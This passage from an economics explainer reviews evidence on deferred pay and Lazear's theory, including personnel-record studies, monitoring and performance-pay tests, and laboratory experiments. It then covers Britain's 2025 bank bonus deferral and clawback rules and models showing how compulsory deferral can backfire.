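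Kotlikoff and Gokhale also assume that the firm knows each recruit's productivity from the start. This assumption rules out Harris and Holmström's insurance explanation without testing it, even though insurance would produce the same gap between pay and output. The result for sales staff does not settle which explanation is right, because workers on commission bear risks that their employer could otherwise insure. Kotlikoff and Gokhale warn that their findings apply to a single firm. The version they published in 1992 reports the same decline in productivity with age.

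The company's pension plan provides simpler evidence. Workers gained a large block of pension rights on reaching 55, and much smaller ones in the years before and after. Output doesn't jump at 55, so if total pay matched output each year, wages would have to drop at that age to offset the pension gain. Kotlikoff and Gokhale cite an earlier study by Kotlikoff and Wise, which found similar jumps in many pension plans and no offsetting drop in wages. This shows that employers don't pay people exactly what they produce each year. But employers might reward staying until 55 simply to retain staff, even if no one is tempted to shirk.

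### Evidence for and against from other workplaces

Sessions and Skatun (2017), in *Performance-related pay, efficiency wages and the shape of the tenure-earnings profile*, review several studies that used firms' own records. In the early 1980s, Medoff and Abraham compared supervisors' ratings of workers in the same job grade and found that more experienced workers earned more without getting better ratings. Flabbi and Ichino, Dohmen, and Zwick later found the same pattern in other personnel records. But if firms promote their best people, the workers who have spent longest in a grade are those who were passed over, so their ratings are weak evidence of how a typical worker's output develops.

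Canadian data give the theory less support. *Wages, Productivity and Aging* used a survey from 1999 to 2003 that linked workers to their employers, and estimated productivity from the output of firms with younger and older staff. Pay exceeded productivity for people aged 55 and over with at least an undergraduate degree, but the two did not differ significantly for anyone else. However, the study grouped workers by age, and an employer owes no deferred pay to a 55-year-old who joined last year. Averaging recent hires with long-serving workers could hide a gap between pay and productivity that exists only among those with long service.

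Another result contrary to Lazear's theory comes from Kahn and Lang (1986), who examined the hours people said they would like to work. The theory implies that senior workers earn more than they produce, so they should want to work longer than their employers allow. Kotlikoff and Gokhale report that the answers instead suggested that older workers produce more than they earn.

Economists have questioned whether pay rises with tenure. A worker's pay may grow because he has spent more years in the labour market, so he might have earned as much after changing employers. Altonji and Shakotko (1987) found that wages did not rise with service in a particular firm, but other economists disagreed. Sessions and Skatun call the link between seniority and pay one of the most robust findings in labour economics, but they list three studies that dispute it.

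### Jobs that are easy to watch

Economists can test the theory without measuring output by comparing jobs that are easy to monitor with jobs that are not. An employer who can easily see whether someone is working has no need to hold back pay. Hutchens (1987), in *A Test of Lazear's Theory of Delayed Payment Contracts*, used repetitive tasks as a sign that a job is easy to monitor. He combined a long-running American survey of workers with the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, an official guide to what each occupation involves, to test whether repetitive jobs tended to lack four features of a Lazear contract: pensions, mandatory retirement, long service and high wages for older workers. According to Sessions and Skatun's review, these features do tend to be absent from jobs that are easy to monitor.

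Repetitive jobs also require less training, which could by itself explain short service and flat wages. A lack of training less easily explains why mandatory retirement is rarer in these jobs, so that part of the test favours Lazear more clearly. Sessions and Theodoropoulos (2013) later found in British data on employers and their employees that pay rose less steeply with tenure where monitoring was closer, a pattern that insurance would not explain.

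Performance pay should have a similar effect. The three-year job in the earlier example pays 70, 100 and 100 and then a pension of 30, just enough to deter a worker who would gain 30 by shirking. If shirking reduces his output by 50 and he earns a 40 per cent commission on his output, shirking costs him 20 in commission, and his net gain from it falls to 10. The employer can then pay an honest worker 90, 100 and 100, with a pension of only 10.

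Sessions and Skatun derive this flattening in a two-period model where the employer occasionally catches workers shirking and dismisses them. In the model, effort and pay both rise less steeply with tenure when part of pay depends on output than under a fixed wage. The model includes no training, so any rise in pay must come from incentives.

Brown and Sessions (2006) looked for the effect in Britain by extending Lazear and Moore's comparison of employees with the self-employed to include workers on performance pay. If incentives explain the slope, these workers' pay should rise faster than self-employed earnings and more slowly than ordinary wages. Sessions and Skatun report that the evidence supported this prediction. But workers who choose performance pay may already be more skilled, which would also flatten their earnings for the reason Kawaguchi gave about the self-employed. Sessions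 and Skatun do not model this choice.

Adams and Heywood studied worker effort in *Does deferred compensation increase worker effort?* (2011). Deferred pay should motivate a worker less if he may soon lose his job for reasons unrelated to his conduct, because he has less to lose by shirking. In American and Australian data, workers with pensions or steeper wage profiles reported working harder, and the difference was smaller where job loss was more likely. The workers rated their own effort, and conscientious people may prefer jobs with pensions. But that general preference would not obviously explain why the difference was smaller in less secure jobs.

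### Lazear's contract in the laboratory

In a laboratory, the experimenter decides who gets which contract, and nobody gains skills over the years or leaves for a better match. Huck, Seltzer and Wallace had some participants act as firms, which offered wages, and others as workers, who chose their effort over three periods. Their 2004 paper, *Deferred Compensation and Gift Exchange*, reports that workers responded strongly to wages due in later periods. In about 70 per cent of cases, they chose the effort that was best for them given the offer. Some firms hesitated to defer pay at first but learned that it benefited them.

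Workers also made more effort when another person offered them higher pay than the theory predicts, but not when a computer made the same offer, so some of the extra effort was a response to generosity. Without the computer comparison, that effort could be mistaken for a response to the threat of losing a deferred wage.

*Deferred Compensation in Multiperiod Labor Contracts*, the published article by Huck, Seltzer and Wallace (2011), also varies whether the firm must keep its promises. Under full commitment, the firm must pay the wages it has announced. In a second condition it can break its promise, and in a third it has no formal commitment but can build a reputation for paying deferred wages. A selfish firm that can break its promise gains nothing by paying a deferred wage once the work is finished, unless it wants to keep the trust of later workers. A worker who expects the firm not to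 pay should shirk, whatever it has announced. The same problem arises in Ray's model, where the employer would like to dismiss a worker just before his large raise.

Sessions and Skatun count the experiment as support for the view that incentives explain rising pay. The experiment is strong evidence that people can understand a deferred reward and work for it, but it can't show how much of the rise in ordinary wages comes from such rewards.

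### The rules on bankers' bonuses

The law in many countries requires banks to defer part of the bonuses they pay. A risky loan can look profitable for years, and a banker who has already received his whole bonus has little to lose if it fails.

In Britain, the rules cover "material risk takers", bank employees whose work can significantly affect the bank's risks. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the banks, and the Financial Conduct Authority relaxed these rules in October 2025. Under the PRA's *PS21/25* (2025), a bank must defer at least 40 per cent of the first £660,000 of a bonus and 60 per cent of anything above that. The deferral must last at least four years, and the bank may release the money no faster than in equal yearly instalments. The rules became mandatory on 1 January 2026 for banks whose performance year is the calendar year, according to the law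 firm A&O Shearman.

For a bonus of £1 million, the bank must therefore defer £468,000, made up of £264,000 of the first £660,000 and £204,000 of the rest. It can release £117,000 a year over four years. Under the old rules, a highly paid senior manager had to wait for £600,000 of the same bonus, receiving none of it for the first three years and the last part after seven. The PRA (2025) gives the longest wait as eight years, because managers had to keep any shares for up to a year after receiving them.

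At least half of a bonus must be in shares or similar instruments. The bank can now put more of these instruments into the deferred part and pay more of the cash immediately. In its statement *Remuneration* (2025), the PRA still expects bankers to hold undeferred shares for at least a year. Some employees are exempt from the deferral rules, including anyone whose total pay is at most £660,000 and whose bonus is no more than 33 per cent of it.

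The European Union requires a minimum of four to five years, according to Mercer's *EU financial regulator updates sound remuneration guidelines* (2021). Before the guidelines were revised, the minimum was three to five years. Britain's four years are at the lower end of the current EU range.

Some evidence supports the choice of four years. The PRA examined how long the bad results of risky decisions took to come to light. In recent years, about 70 per cent emerged within four years, and less than half within three. A fourth year of deferral therefore catches at least another fifth of cases, but still misses the roughly 30 per cent that take longer. In *Only Time Will Tell*, Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp find that if an impatient agent also dislikes risk, the best contract spreads rewards over more dates, similar to a bonus released in yearly parts.

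Regulators rely on clawback, the recovery of money the banker has already received, for problems that emerge later. The PRA's (2025) rules require banks to be able to claw back a bonus for at least seven years after awarding it. The bank can extend this period to at least ten years for senior managers if an investigation is under way. It must make all reasonable efforts to recover an appropriate amount if there is reasonable evidence of misbehaviour or material error, or after a material failure of risk management. It should also cut deferred bonuses in those cases, and when its business suffers a material downturn.

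A bank can cut a deferred bonus by keeping money it has not yet paid out. To claw back a bonus it has already paid, the bank has to find the former employee and prove its case, and the employee must still have money to repay.

### When a compulsory delay backfires

A bank that gains from careful lending already has a reason to defer bonuses. A legal minimum deferral period changes the bank's behaviour only if the bank would otherwise pay sooner, and the bank can then also change the salary and the size of the bonus. Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp analyse these responses in *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*. A moderate requirement reliably makes a manager take more care over risk only if his outside option is good enough. For a manager with worse alternatives, the effect depends on how information about his work arrives over time. A strict requirement always makes managers take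 less care.

The earlier loan officer example can illustrate these results if the officer can choose how carefully to check. He chooses a level of care a between 0 and 1, which costs him 10a² and makes the loan safe with probability a. A safe loan is worth 40 more to the bank than an unsafe one. The bank pays him a bonus after a whole number of years if the loan is still sound, and can add a salary at the start. As before, an unsafe loan has an even chance of defaulting each year, the bank discounts at 0.9 and the officer discounts at 0.81. His alternative is worth either nothing or 12.

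| Minimum wait for the bonus | Care if his alternative is worth 0 | Care if his alternative is worth 12 | Salary if his alternative is worth 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 3 years | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0 |
| 4 years | 0.62 | 0.96 | 1.5 |
| 5 years | 0.57 | 0.83 | 4.6 |
| 7 years | 0.47 | 0.63 | 8.0 |

If the officer has no good alternative, the bank again chooses a three-year wait on its own. A longer wait makes care more expensive, so the bank accepts less of it.

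If his alternative is worth 12, the bank has to offer him a well-paid job with or without a rule. Without one, it offers a bonus of 33 after two years. An unsafe loan has a one-in-four chance of lasting that long, so he can get the bonus by luck, which makes the job more attractive. A three-year rule makes a lucky bonus less likely and makes him wait longer, so the bank has to raise the bonus to about 41 to keep him. He then takes more care because he has more to lose.

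When bonuses must be deferred for at least five or seven years, they become so expensive a way to pay an impatient employee that the bank replaces much of the bonus with salary, which he receives whether or not the loan is sound. With a seven-year minimum, he takes less care than he would without any rule, whichever outside option he has.

In its announcement, Britain's PRA says that banks have been making fixed pay a larger share of total pay, and that shorter deferral should help reverse this trend. But a cap on bonuses, which Britain removed in 2023, also gave banks a reason to raise salaries, so the trend alone can't show how much deferral contributed.

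The officer in the example has only one task. *Regulating deferred incentive pay* studies an agent who must also bring in new business. The bank can count new business at once, but it learns the quality of his checks only gradually. A compulsory delay in pay can make him more or less diligent, depending on how important new business is. Hoffmann and colleagues also find that regulators should require no deferral in some cases, while in others a rule achieves the best outcome possible given that the manager's care is hidden.

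### Whether the workers were short of money

None of these tests of rising pay compares workers who could have afforded a deposit with workers who could not. Kotlikoff and Gokhale knew each employee's age, sex, broad occupation and earnings, but had no data on savings. Their results are consistent both with workers paying their own deposits through low starting wages and with employers having to add a premium because workers have nothing to pay in. They acknowledge that both theories predict the same relation between age and pay. Sessions and Skatun rule out deposits by assumption.

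Research on finance comes closer, because it examines whether workers earn a rent. In *Investment banking careers*, an earlier version of their theory of bankers' pay, Axelson and Bond (2011) cite a study by Philippon and Reshef that followed the same people across jobs. Pay in finance remained unusually high after the study controlled for lasting differences between workers and for hours worked. An agent without money would earn such a premium, but other frictions could also produce it. Axelson and Bond assume in their model that workers start "penniless".

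That assumption fits a graduate recruit much better than the senior managers who faced the strictest bonus rules. Someone who earns more than £660,000 a year could probably put up a substantial deposit. The main reasons for deferring such managers' bonuses are that bad decisions can stay hidden for a long time and that money is hard to recover once the bank has paid it.
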